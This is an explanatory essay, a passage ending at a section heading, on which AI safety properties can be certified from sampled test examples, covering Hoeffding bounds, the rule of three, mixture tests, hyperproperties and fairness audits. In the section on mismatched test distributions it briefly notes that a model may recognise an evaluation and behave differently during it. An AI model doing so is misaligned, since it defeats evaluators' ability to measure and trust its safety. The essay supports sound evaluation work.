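# Which AI safety properties can be estimated one example at a time, and which cannot

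## What does it take to certify a safety property from examples?

A safety certificate for an AI system is a statement that some measure of harm is below a limit, with a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. The evidence usually comes from sampling. An evaluator runs the system on a set of test inputs, scores each response, averages the scores, and uses statistics to extend the result to untested inputs. This method suits harms that show up in a single response, such as usable instructions for a weapon. It works less well for other harms, such as those that appear only in comparisons between groups of people or build up over months. A small amount of mathematics, most of it decades old, determines how far the method still applies in those cases.

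### An ordinary safety test

In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card (the test results that accompany a release) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1. One test uses harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic grades whether each response helped with the requested harm and reports the share that did not. Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (±0.73 points) through the programming interface without a system prompt (standing instructions that a product places before the user's words). On the consumer site claude.ai, with a system prompt, it scored 99.53% (±0.08 points).

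An *example* is one unit that receives a score. Here it is a request and its response, but in the same system card's multi-turn tests it is a whole conversation, which passes only if the model behaved appropriately throughout. A *distribution* assigns a probability to every example that could come up, where examples vary in policy area, language, wording and the answer the model happens to produce. A sample is *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed) when every example comes from the same distribution and none affects another. Rolls of one die are i.i.d., but cards dealt without replacement are not, because each card changes the odds for the next.

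The *expectation* of a score is its average over the distribution of examples, weighted by their probability. If a harmful response scores 1 and a harmless one 0, the expectation is the probability p that a new example gets a harmful response. The evaluator measures m, the share of harmful responses in a sample of n examples. What follows concerns the difference between m and p. A property is a *per-example average* if it equals the expectation of a score computed from one example alone, and a formal test determines which properties qualify.

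The meaning of p depends on the distribution being sampled. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) holds one prompt fixed and varies only the model's randomness, so its p is the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt and gives no information about other prompts. This randomness can change the safety verdict. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, agreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs only 92.5% of the time. An evaluator who wants to label particular prompts as safe or unsafe should therefore run each one several times. Estimating the average rate across prompts doesn't require repeated runs, because that p includes both the model's randomness and the choice of prompt, so one answer to each of many fresh prompts gives an unbiased estimate.

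A certificate also requires a maximum acceptable failure rate, which statistics cannot supply. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first set this rate and the range of inputs over which it must hold. The developer then computes an upper bound on the true failure rate from samples, and the system passes only if that bound does not exceed the authority's limit. They compare the choice of limit to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in exchange for mobility. A system that does not pass may still be safe enough, because the sample may have been too small.

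### From a sample to a limit

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound on how far a sample average is likely to stray from its expectation. The usual statement, as in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, concerns a sum S of n independent quantities, where the i-th always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ. For any t > 0,

P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²)

For scores between 0 and 1 the sum in the denominator is n. Writing t = nε turns the statement about a total into one about an average:

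P(|m − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Then ε = 0.01 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so 0.0002 · n ≥ ln 40 ≈ 3.689, which gives n = 18,445. With that many examples, an observed failure rate of 3% supports the claim that the true rate lies between 2% and 4%. If only the upper limit matters, as in a certificate, the bound needs only one of the two tails, and 14,979 examples suffice.

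The required number of examples, n, grows with 1/ε², so estimating to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.84 million examples. Raising the confidence level has a much smaller effect, since going from 95% to 99% increases n only from 18,445 to 26,492. The required number doesn't depend on the size of the model or how many prompts could exist, and the evaluator doesn't need access to the model's internals.

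The 95% describes the procedure. If evaluators repeated the whole test many times with fresh samples, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true p. Any others would miss it because of an unlucky sample, and evaluators cannot tell from the data whether a given interval is one of these. A common mistake is to read the figure as a 95% probability that this particular system is safe.

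Hoeffding's inequality holds for any scores between 0 and 1, including the worst case, where half are 0 and half are 1. When failures are rare the scores hardly vary, and the bound is much looser than it has to be. Levy and Perl call such bounds "notoriously conservative" and warn that developers might retrain or abandon systems that are in fact safe enough. Methods that get by with less data tend to pay for it with an extra assumption. RoMA, the tool that Levy and Perl build on, estimates the chance of a failure from a bell curve fitted to the model's confidence scores. With language models and random typing errors the scores often fail the check for a bell shape, and the formal guarantee then lapses. (The estimates themselves held up well in one comparison with an exhaustive count, landing within 0.17 percentage points of the truth.)

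### When the test finds no failures

For yes-or-no scores a sharper argument exists, and it is simplest when the test turns up no failures at all. If each of n independent examples fails with probability p, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

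For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). At the time, some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. The paper gives the rule for series of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without complications, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above roughly 3%, at 95% confidence.

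By the exact equation, certifying a 1% limit requires 299 clean examples, and a 0.1% limit requires 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, where a clean result would put the limit at 0.57%. The one-sided Hoeffding bound for the same result is 5.4%, more than nine times as high. The gap between the two methods widens as the target rate p falls, because the number of examples n grows only with 1/p under the exact equation. For very small probabilities, though, even that is too many examples to test.

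The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri and colleagues use, extends the calculation to any number of failures. Its upper limit is the p at which the probability of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer equals the permitted error. One failure in 520 examples raises the one-sided limit from 0.57% to about 0.9%. Nazeri and colleagues also want a lower limit, so they split the permitted error between the two sides. At 95% confidence, the upper limit with no failures then becomes roughly 3.7/n.

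An evaluator who also uses the test to choose among systems needs more examples. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) deals with guardrails, language models that a developer instructs to block malicious inputs. The method compares N candidate instructions and bounds each one's rate of missed attacks with a Clopper–Pearson limit. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one does well by luck, so the method divides the permitted chance of error by N. With 20 candidates and an overall 5%, each gets 0.25%. For a candidate with no missed attacks in n examples, the rule of three's limit of 3/n then becomes about 6/n, so certifying the same limit takes about twice as many examples. An evaluator who reports 3/n for the best of 20 versions overstates the evidence.

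### What both bounds assume

Hoeffding's inequality and the zero-failure bound turn test results into a certificate for a deployed system only if four things hold:

- an evaluator can compute each score from one example alone;
- the examples are independent of one another;
- the test draws from the same distribution as deployment;
- the system does not change.

The scoring rule defines the event whose probability is p. Kaur points out that harm rates depend on the scoring rule, the sampling and the way testers try to provoke the harm, as well as on the model, and that a stricter judge produces a higher rate from identical responses. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative, and many of the responses it counted against Fable 5.1 discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt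 Stress Testing* (2026), the comparison between models depends on the definition of failure. GPT-OSS gave gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. Nazeri and colleagues call the scorer a "safety oracle", which can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The certificate bounds the rate at which the chosen scorer flags responses, so harms it cannot detect are not counted.

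Test examples can fail to be independent without the tester noticing. The 9,000 answers per model in the stress-testing work came from only 90 prompts. If all 9,000 had been harmless, treating them as independent draws would give a limit of about 0.03%. But if the answers to any given prompt always agreed, the test would provide only 90 independent pieces of evidence about prompts in general, and the limit would be about 3.3%. The actual limit would be between these two, depending on how similar the answers to each prompt are. Anthropic's new test for influence operations has a similar structure, with ten conversations generated from each of 16 scenarios.

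The assumption that test examples match those in deployment is probably the one that fails most often. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the intervals are larger for the wider population, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on that population. Even the wider population consists of questions like those in the benchmark, which may not resemble what users ask.

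Fable 5.1's failure rate was 5.33% on the bare interface and 0.47% on claude.ai, an elevenfold difference for the same underlying model, so a limit established on claude.ai would be badly wrong for a company that builds on the bare interface. Both figures are rates among harmful requests. In the stress-testing work, the forecast number of failures is the failure rate times the expected number of queries, so a million requests like those in Anthropic's test would produce about 53,000 failures on the bare interface. A million ordinary requests would produce far fewer, because most of them ask for nothing harmful.

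Levy and Perl also cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying in 5 to 20% of cases after minor changes in phrasing. An attacker who searches for phrasing that works is not sampling from the test distribution, and Levy and Perl's certificate does not cover malicious attacks. Kaur adds that a model may recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it. If it does, adding more test examples doesn't help, because they all come from the wrong distribution.

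Levy and Perl require a new certificate whenever a developer materially updates the system or its field of use changes. Repeating their procedure is practical because it needs only fresh samples. No part of the old certificate carries over, so a 3/n limit for last month's model does not apply to this month's.

### Four harms that strain the assumptions

Unfairness between groups is a difference between two rates, so it can't be scored on a single decision. Cumulative harm builds up over many steps or many months of use, each of which may look harmless but changes the situation for the next. Correlated failure occurs when many copies of a model fail together. This doesn't change the expected number of failures, but a thousand in one morning can do damage that a thousand spread over a year would not. A single catastrophe can outweigh all the ordinary outcomes combined, and a test of feasible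 size will most likely not include one.

Whether a harm is a per-example average does not determine whether anyone can certify it. A gap in error rates between two groups is not a per-example average, yet an evaluator can often bound it with a few thousand examples from each group. The probability that a task ends in disaster is a per-example average, with each task scored 1 for disaster and 0 for anything else. But if the acceptable probability is one in a billion, an evaluator needs about three billion independent tasks with no disasters to support that limit.

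## Which properties are averages over single examples, and which are not?

In machine learning, the usual name for a per-example average is a *decomposable loss*. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, define it for predictors. A predictor h receives the features x of a case, such as the text of a prompt, and returns a number h(x) between 0 and 1. The true label y is either 0 or 1. A loss L assigns one number to the predictor's performance on a whole distribution D of cases. The loss is decomposable if there is a scoring function ℓ such that, for every distribution D and every predictor h,

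L_D(h) = E[ℓ(x, y, h(x))]

where the expectation is over cases from D. The same ℓ has to work for every distribution. Otherwise any property would qualify, because one could simply give every example a score equal to the property's value. The error rate is decomposable, with a score of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. So is the average squared error, with the score (h(x) − y)².

The false positive rate is not an average over single examples. For a guardrail, this is the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail blocks. Rothblum and Yona point out that the weight of one mistake depends on how common the negative label is. One wrongful block adds 0.11 percentage points to the rate if the test set contains 900 harmless prompts, but a full point if it contains 100. The blocked prompt alone is therefore not enough to calculate how much the block adds to the rate.

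Calibration and individual fairness are also not averages over single examples. A predictor is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often events happen. For example, it rains on 80% of the days to which a calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. One dry day after such a forecast is not an error, so calibration has no meaning for a single case. *Individual fairness* requires similar people to receive similar treatment, so a violation always involves at least two people.

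### The mixture test

Using the definition alone, proving that a property is not a per-example average would mean ruling out every possible scoring function. Blending two populations gives a quicker test. Let P and Q be two distributions of examples, and let the blend λP + (1 − λ)Q draw each example from P with probability λ and from Q otherwise. If a property θ is a per-example average, then

θ(λP + (1 − λ)Q) = λ · θ(P) + (1 − λ) · θ(Q)

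This equation holds because each example's probability in the blend is the weighted average of its probabilities in P and Q. If the equation fails for even one pair of populations, the property is not an average over single examples.

Suppose that on one website 900 of every 1,000 prompts are harmless and the guardrail blocks 9 of them, a false positive rate of 1%. On a second site, only 100 of every 1,000 are harmless and it blocks 50 of them, a rate of 50%. In an equal blend of the two, 1,000 of every 2,000 prompts are harmless and the guardrail blocks 59 of them, so the false positive rate is 5.9%, well below the 25.5% halfway between the two sites' rates. The share of *all* prompts that the guardrail wrongly blocks does pass the test, because it is 0.9% on the first site, 5% on the second and 2.95% in the blend, exactly halfway.

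The test also works in the other direction when there are finitely many possible examples, as there are for a language model with a limit on the length of prompts and answers. Any distribution is then a blend of trivial populations, each containing one example over and over. If θ passes for every blend, the score of an example is just the value of θ on its trivial population. (With infinitely many possible examples, this also needs a continuity condition.)

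The maximum loss is not an average over single examples, because the maximum loss on a mix of two populations is the larger of their two maximums rather than their average. CVaR, the average loss over a set fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst tenth, is not one either, because the worst tenth of the mix may come entirely from one population.

### Two examples at a time, or more

A property that cannot be estimated by scoring examples one at a time might be estimated by scoring them in pairs or larger sets. An estimate is *unbiased* if it is right on average over repeated samples. Ferguson (2005), in *U-Statistics*, defines the *degree* of a property as the smallest number m for which some function h(x₁, …, xₘ) of m i.i.d. examples is an unbiased estimate under every distribution in the family considered, so per-example averages have degree one.

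Halmos (1946), in *The Theory of Unbiased Estimation*, established when such a function exists. As Abbasi (2008), in *On Limiting Distributions of Estimation of Central Moments*, states the theorem, a property has an unbiased estimate if and only if it is an m-fold integral,

θ(P) = ∫ … ∫ h(x₁, …, xₘ) dP(x₁) … dP(xₘ)

The function h is the *kernel*, and the integral is its average over all ways of drawing m independent examples. The distribution P appears m times in the formula, which makes θ a polynomial in P. Blending shows what this means. If m examples come from λP + (1 − λ)Q, the chance that exactly k of them come from P is

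C(m, k) · λᵏ · (1 − λ)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. The expectation of h is a weighted sum of such terms, so it is a polynomial in λ of degree at most m. The mixture test is the simplest case. As λ runs from 0 to 1, a per-example average follows a straight line and a property of degree two follows at most a parabola. A property whose curve is not a polynomial has no unbiased estimate from any fixed number of examples.

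Conversely, when a distribution has finitely many outcomes, any polynomial of degree d in the outcome probabilities has an unbiased estimator from d or more samples. Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* and use it to test whether two yes-or-no variables are independent within each subgroup of a population. They estimate the square of p₀₀p₁₁ − p₀₁p₁₀, where pᵢⱼ is the probability that the first variable is i and the second is j. This square is zero exactly when the variables are independent. It has degree four, so estimating it without bias takes at least four samples from a subgroup.

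Variance is the standard example of a property of degree two. Let p be the probability that a model's answer to one fixed prompt is harmful, so that the variance of the yes-or-no score is p(1 − p). Any score based on a single answer equals a if the answer is harmful and b if it isn't, so its expectation is ap + b(1 − p). This is linear in p and the variance is quadratic, so no such score can have the variance as its expectation for every p. A score based on two independent answers can, if it is ½ when the verdicts differ and 0 when they agree. The verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected score is p(1 − p). For any two numerical scores x₁ and x₂, the general kernel is (x₁ − x₂)²/2. The probability of disagreement is also a natural measure of the instability seen in repeated runs of Llama 3.1 8B.

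With more than two answers, an evaluator can average the kernel over every pair. Hoeffding named these averages *U-statistics* in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution* (1948). One of his examples is Gini's mean difference, the average absolute difference between two randomly chosen values. Halmos had already proved that, over a broad enough family of distributions, the symmetric estimate has the lowest variance of all unbiased estimates. For the variance kernel, this average is the usual sample variance, with n − 1 in the denominator.

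A higher degree doesn't make a property much harder to estimate when n is large. Ferguson shows that the variance of a U-statistic shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does for an ordinary average. One simple way to bound the error is to split the sample into separate pairs, which are independent of one another, and apply Hoeffding's inequality to them. Estimating the chance of disagreement to within one percentage point at 95% confidence then takes 18,445 pairs, or 36,890 answers, twice as many as an ordinary rate needs.

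An unbiased estimate can also take a value that the true quantity cannot. The product x₁x₂ is an unbiased estimate of the squared mean, but if the two measurements are 1 and −1, the estimate is −1, and a squared mean cannot be negative.

### When no fixed number of examples is enough

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here √(p(1 − p)). With n yes-or-no examples, the expectation of any estimate is a polynomial in p. Course notes for Simon Fraser University's *STAT 801* use this to prove that the observed rate is the only unbiased estimate of p based on the number of failures. The graph of √(p(1 − p)) becomes vertical as p approaches 0, which no polynomial's graph does, so the standard deviation has no unbiased estimate from any fixed n. Most ratios have none either. A false positive rate, for example, is the probability that a prompt is harmless and blocked, divided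 by the probability that it is harmless, and this is not a polynomial when the denominator can vary.

A certificate needs only an upper limit, not an unbiased estimate. If a test shows that p is at most 1%, the standard deviation is at most √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995, with the same confidence. For the false positive rate, the evaluator can treat the harmless prompts in the sample as a smaller i.i.d. sample.

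Ratios are hard to estimate when the denominator is tiny. If only one prompt in a million is harmless, a sample of 10,000 will probably contain none, so the test sets no limit on an error rate among harmless prompts. Rothblum and Yona require the loss on a large enough sample to approximate the true loss. Calibration error meets their conditions, but weighted sums of false positive and false negative rates do not, presumably because no sample size is large enough for every possible share of negatives.

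The chance of at least one failure in N independent uses shows most clearly how estimating and bounding differ. It equals

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is a polynomial of degree N in p. With fewer than N examples no unbiased estimate exists, so for a million uses an evaluator would need a million examples. But the expression rises with p, so any upper limit on p gives an upper limit on the whole. With 2,995 clean examples, p is at most 0.1%, and the chance of a failure in 100 uses is at most 9.5%. For 1,000 uses the limit is already 63%. To bring it down to 5%, the evaluator needs

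n = N · ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4 · N

clean examples, or 58,404 for 1,000 uses. A bound is available for any number of uses, but keeping it useful takes about 58 clean tests for every use it covers.

### The worst input

An attacker who searches for the most damaging prompt cares about the maximum loss over all inputs. Without a further assumption, no number of tested examples can put a limit on this maximum. Suppose a million tests of one system produce only small losses, and a second system is identical except that one prompt, which appears with probability one in a billion, causes an enormous loss. A million tests miss that prompt with probability 99.9%, so the results for the two systems will almost always look the same. A method that gives a correct upper limit 95% of the time for both systems would therefore have to give one high enough for the second. Since the enormous loss could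 be of any size, that limit would have to be the top of the loss scale, which the evaluator knew before testing.

The maximum is much harder to estimate than the standard deviation because a tiny change in the distribution of prompts can move it a lot. Mixing in the dangerous prompt with any probability above zero raises the maximum by the full amount. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no score has no unbiased estimate either, but a change too small to show up in a large sample can only move it slightly.

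A sample of n examples does limit how often worse losses occur: at 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of future examples will exceed the worst loss in the sample, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The sample doesn't limit how large those losses could be.

The expected worst loss in N uses is an intermediate case. Its kernel is the largest of N scores, so N examples are enough for an unbiased estimate. Bally and Caramellino (2018), in *Total variation distance between stochastic polynomials and invariance principles*, say that their methods, built for polynomial kernels, cannot handle a kernel of this kind. As N grows, the expected worst loss approaches the true maximum, but the number of examples needed also grows.

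### Properties of one run and properties of several

Computer security researchers drew a similar distinction. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by the set of all its possible runs, called *traces*. A *trace property* is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies it if all its traces are in that set. "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is a trace property because each run passes or fails on its own, and one failing run proves a violation.

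A *hyperproperty* is a property of the whole set of runs. Formally the term includes trace properties, but people use it for requirements that can't be checked one run at a time. The classic example is *noninterference*, which requires that the commands of users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance see. An assistant might, for example, have access to a confidential salary file and also answer questions from outsiders. Each answer may look harmless, and the leak appears only when someone compares runs with different salaries in the file and finds that the answers differ.

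Removing behaviours from a system can break a hyperproperty, although it never breaks a trace property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that requires them to be independent of the secret. If a developer removes behaviours until the system always outputs the secret bit, it violates the policy, even though the original system could already do everything that the new one does.

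Some hyperproperties involve only a fixed number of runs. One example, from Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), is *observational determinism*, which requires that any two runs with the same public input look the same to an outside observer. One can check it by building a *product* of the system with itself. The product runs two copies side by side, and each of its states is a pair of states, one from each copy. A pair of runs that violates the property in the original system then corresponds to a single run of the product. With k copies, the same construction handles violations that involve k runs.

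The product has a statistical counterpart. The chance that two independent runs disagree has degree two for the original system, but it is a per-example average for the doubled system, where one example consists of two runs. Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, test such probabilities by sampling tuples of runs. Their method draws runs until the evidence favours one side of a threshold, and assumes that the true probability is not too close to that threshold. They applied it to four security problems, including a timing leak in encryption, and report correct answers in all four.

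Observational determinism would be the wrong requirement for a language model, because the model may answer the same question differently each time without leaking anything. *Probabilistic noninterference*, which Wang and colleagues also cover, requires each public output to have the same probability whatever the secret is. To test this, the evaluator compares how often an output appears with different file contents, just as a test for a fairness gap compares rates between groups.

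The distinction between trace properties and hyperproperties does not match the distinction between properties that can and cannot be estimated one example at a time. Clarkson and Schneider count a limit on mean response time over all runs as a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others. If each run contains one request, this mean is also a per-example average, and an evaluator can estimate it from a modest sample when response times have a known upper limit. A rule that the system never writes to the network after reading a file is a trace property, but no amount of sampling can prove that the system never breaks it.

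### Estimating a maximum from its tail

*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) combines averages and maxima in one specification. In one example, an attacker gets a single guess at a user's password. The measure is the success rate of the best guess, which is calculated by averaging each guess's success over users and then taking the maximum over guesses.

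For averages they use Hoeffding's inequality, which fixes the number of runs in advance. For maxima they use *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a first sample and choose a high threshold u, such as its 95th percentile.
2. Keep the values above u and record how far each one exceeds it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses. This is a family of curves with a scale σ and a shape ξ.
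4. If ξ is negative, the fitted curve ends at u − σ/ξ, which is the estimate of the maximum. Otherwise it has no end, and the estimate is infinite.
5. Keep drawing runs until the estimated margin of error is small enough.

For example, with u = 10, σ = 2 and ξ = −0.5, the estimated maximum is 14. Nobody knows beforehand how many runs the last step will take. Ahmadian and Torfah therefore sort specifications by how many runs they need, separating those with only averages from those that contain a maximum or minimum.

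The procedure avoids the impossibility argument by assuming that the values just above the threshold indicate how the tail ends. The prompt that causes an enormous loss once in a billion uses violates this assumption, because it can't be predicted from the ordinary losses. The Pareto shape and the margin of error are also large-sample approximations, so the stated 95% confidence is less secure than Hoeffding's. Extreme value forecasts of rare failures in language models rely on the same assumption about the tail.

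In simulations with known answers, the method's estimates stayed within tolerance. For the password system, with between 10⁴ and 10¹² possible passwords, every estimate was within 0.003 of the true success rate, against a tolerance of 0.02, and took between 17 and 37 million samples. A second test estimated how much a chip's power consumption reveals about its secret key. Going from an 8-bit to a 16-bit register raised the number of samples from 1.5 million to 341 million. In both cases the estimate was slightly too low (21.23 millivolts against a true 22.0 for the larger register), though within the tolerance of 4. A safety certificate would therefore have to use the estimate plus the tolerance.

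The method fails on yes-or-no scores, which have no continuous tail to fit, so it can't be used for most safety tests that count harmful responses unless the scorer also grades severity. For yes-or-no properties, Ahmadian and Torfah instead use a sequential test, which can miss events rarer than its tolerance. In some of their comparisons, the statistical tool reported that the system satisfied the property, but an exhaustive checker found a rare violation.

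### Three classes, and how to move between them

Properties fall into three classes, depending on what i.i.d. examples can establish about them.

**Per-example averages** have degree one. When the scores have a known range, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average using a sample of any size. Without a known range, even an average can be impossible to estimate reliably. For example, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening on each use and a cost of a trillion dollars adds $1,000 to the average cost per use, but a million tests would almost certainly miss it.

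**I.i.d. examples can still bound some properties that are not averages**, including the variance, the standard deviation and the chance of at least one failure in N independent uses. They can also bound the false positive rate if the sample contains enough harmless prompts, gaps between groups' error rates if it contains enough relevant examples from each group, and CVaR if the losses have a known range.

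**Some properties cannot be determined from i.i.d. examples**, however many there are. One is the maximum over all inputs, since any finite sample can miss the input that produces it. Others depend on how examples relate to one another, which independent draws cannot reveal. If 1,000 copies of a model each have a 1% chance of failing on a given morning, they might fail independently, or they might all fail together on 1% of mornings. An evaluator who tests single copies on separate mornings sees a 1% failure rate in both cases.

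These classes depend on what counts as an example and on how the evaluator samples. Changing either can turn a property into a per-example average:

| Property | With single uses as examples | Change that makes it a per-example average |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harmful responses | Per-example average | None needed |
| Chance that two runs disagree | Can be bounded; degree 2 | Treat a pair of runs as one example |
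| Any failure in N independent uses | Can be bounded; degree N | Treat a batch of N uses as one example |
| False positive rate | Can be bounded; no finite degree | Sample only harmless prompts |
| All copies failing together | Not determined | Treat all copies on one morning as one example |
| Maximum loss over all inputs | Not determined | None; measure the share of inputs above a set loss instead |

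Sampling by group works because it fixes the denominator. When every prompt in the sample is harmless, each wrongful block counts equally. Ferguson extends the notion of degree to sampling by group. The difference between two groups' averages then has degree (1, 1), meaning that one example from each group gives an unbiased estimate. But the evaluator must be able to find members of the group. If only 2% of prompts belong to it and the evaluator can find them only by drawing prompts and discarding the rest, collecting 299 examples takes about 14,950 draws.

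Larger examples also take more testing each, but they can remove an assumption. To show that the chance of any failure in 1,000 uses is below 5%, an evaluator could run 59 batches of 1,000 uses and find no failures. That is 59,000 uses, about as many as the 58,404 single tests calculated earlier. The single tests support the claim only if uses in deployment fail independently, whereas the batches support it even if failures within a batch are linked, as long as the batches are independent of one another and resemble real use.

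Larger examples are harder to collect in sufficient numbers. For the 1,000 copies, an evaluator would need 299 mornings without a joint failure to put the chance of one below 1%. The mornings would have to be independent, and the model could not change between them. A decade of AI use across a whole country could also count as one example, but an evaluator would have only one such decade.

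## Can fairness between groups be certified from samples?

Group fairness measures compare how often something happens to different groups of people. *Demographic parity*, also known as statistical parity, compares the rates at which groups receive a favourable outcome, such as a loan. *Equal opportunity* compares these rates only among people who merit the outcome, such as applicants who would repay. *Equalised odds* requires the rates to be equal across groups both among people who merit the outcome and among people who don't, so that both kinds of error are equally common in every group.

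*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) expresses demographic parity and equal opportunity as differences, which should be close to 0, and *disparate impact* as a ratio of two groups' rates, which should be close to 1. The best-known limit on such a ratio is the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. US federal agencies adopted it in 1978 for employment decisions. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the general form, in which the lowest group's rate divided by the highest must be at least some number τ. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish such ratios for automated hiring tools but sets no minimum.

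A gap between groups can look small as a difference but large as a ratio. If a system wrongly flags 0.1% of one group and 0.4% of another, the difference is 0.3 percentage points, but the second group's error rate is four times as high. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios for this reason. But a ratio depends on which outcome is counted. Approval rates of 99% and 96% have a ratio of 0.97, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, although the second group's rejection rate is four times as high.

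The choice between demographic parity and equal opportunity can matter even more. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, trained a model for demographic parity on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model predicted a high income for men and women at rates only 0.43 points apart. Among people who did earn that much, the gap was 32.33 points, so a certificate of fairness has to specify which measure it uses.

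### Two fair branches and an unfair bank

None of these measures is a per-example average, as the mixture test shows. Suppose a bank has two branches with the same number of applicants. The first approves 90% of applicants from both group A and group B, and 90% of its applicants belong to A. The second approves 10% of each group, and 90% of its applicants belong to B. The gap in approval rates is zero at each branch, so if it were a per-example average, it would also be zero for the whole bank. But the bank as a whole approves 82% of applicants from A and 18% from B, a gap of 64 percentage points.

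A sample might contain 100 applicants from each of two branches. The first branch approves loans for 81 of 90 applicants from group A and 9 of 10 from group B, so both groups have a 90% approval rate. The second approves 1 of 10 from group A and 9 of 90 from group B, so both have a 10% rate. When the branches are combined, group A's approval rate is 82% and group B's is 18%. The gap between the groups is zero within each branch but 64 percentage points in the combined sample, and the ratio of their rates falls from 1 to 0.22.

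Whether this bank is unfair depends on whether the branch is a legitimate reason for a different decision. If it is, the right measure is *conditional statistical parity*, which compares only people who are alike in the legitimate factors. The bank has no gap by that measure. The method in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) can test for conditional statistical parity, among other measures.

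### What a certificate costs

An evaluator can still certify a gap, because each group's rate is an average over that group's members. The simplest method bounds the two rates separately and then combines the bounds. To know the gap to within 5 points at 95% confidence, the evaluator estimates each rate to within 2.5 points and allows each estimate a 2.5% chance of error. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

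2 · exp(−2n · 0.025²) ≤ 0.025, so n ≥ ln 80 / 0.00125 ≈ 3,506

examples from each group. If one group makes up 1% of the population and the evaluator draws people at random, collecting 3,506 of its members takes about 350,600 draws. Sampling each group separately takes 7,012.

Applying Hoeffding's inequality once, to the difference itself, requires fewer examples. The difference between two averages of n scores is a sum of 2n independent terms, each with a range of 1/n, so the bound is 2 · exp(−nε²). For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, this gives 1,476 examples per group. This method also reduces the number of random draws needed, because a sample with 99 majority members for every minority member gives the majority's rate almost exactly. About 746 minority members are then enough, or 74,600 draws.

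In small samples, the observed gap between two groups' approval rates overstates the true gap on average. The signed difference between the rates has an unbiased estimate, but the absolute difference has none. This is because the expected value of any estimate from a fixed number of samples is a polynomial in the two rates, and the absolute difference has a kink at zero, which no polynomial has. If a system approves exactly half of each group and the evaluator tests 100 people from each, the observed gap will average about 5.6 percentage points. An audit that reports the gap without a margin of error could therefore show a system with equal approval rates exceeding a 5-point limit.

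Ratios are harder to certify when the rates are low. Suppose the evaluator tests 3,506 people per group and finds selection rates of 60% and 54%, a ratio of 0.9. With margins of 2.5 points, the ratio is at least 51.5/62.5, or 0.82, and the system passes the four-fifths rule. If the rates are 6% and 5.4%, the observed ratio is still 0.9, but the same margins give a lower bound of only 2.9/8.5, or 0.34. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is tighter for low rates, raises that bound only to about 0.66. An employer that hires few of its applicants therefore needs far more data to show compliance than one that hires many.

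Another reason equal opportunity needs more data is that only people who merit the outcome count. If they are a quarter of each group, getting 3,506 relevant examples per group requires about 14,000 people per group. The evaluator must also know who merits the outcome. A bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so such audits usually rely on a dataset in which the true outcomes are already known.

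### Many overlapping groups

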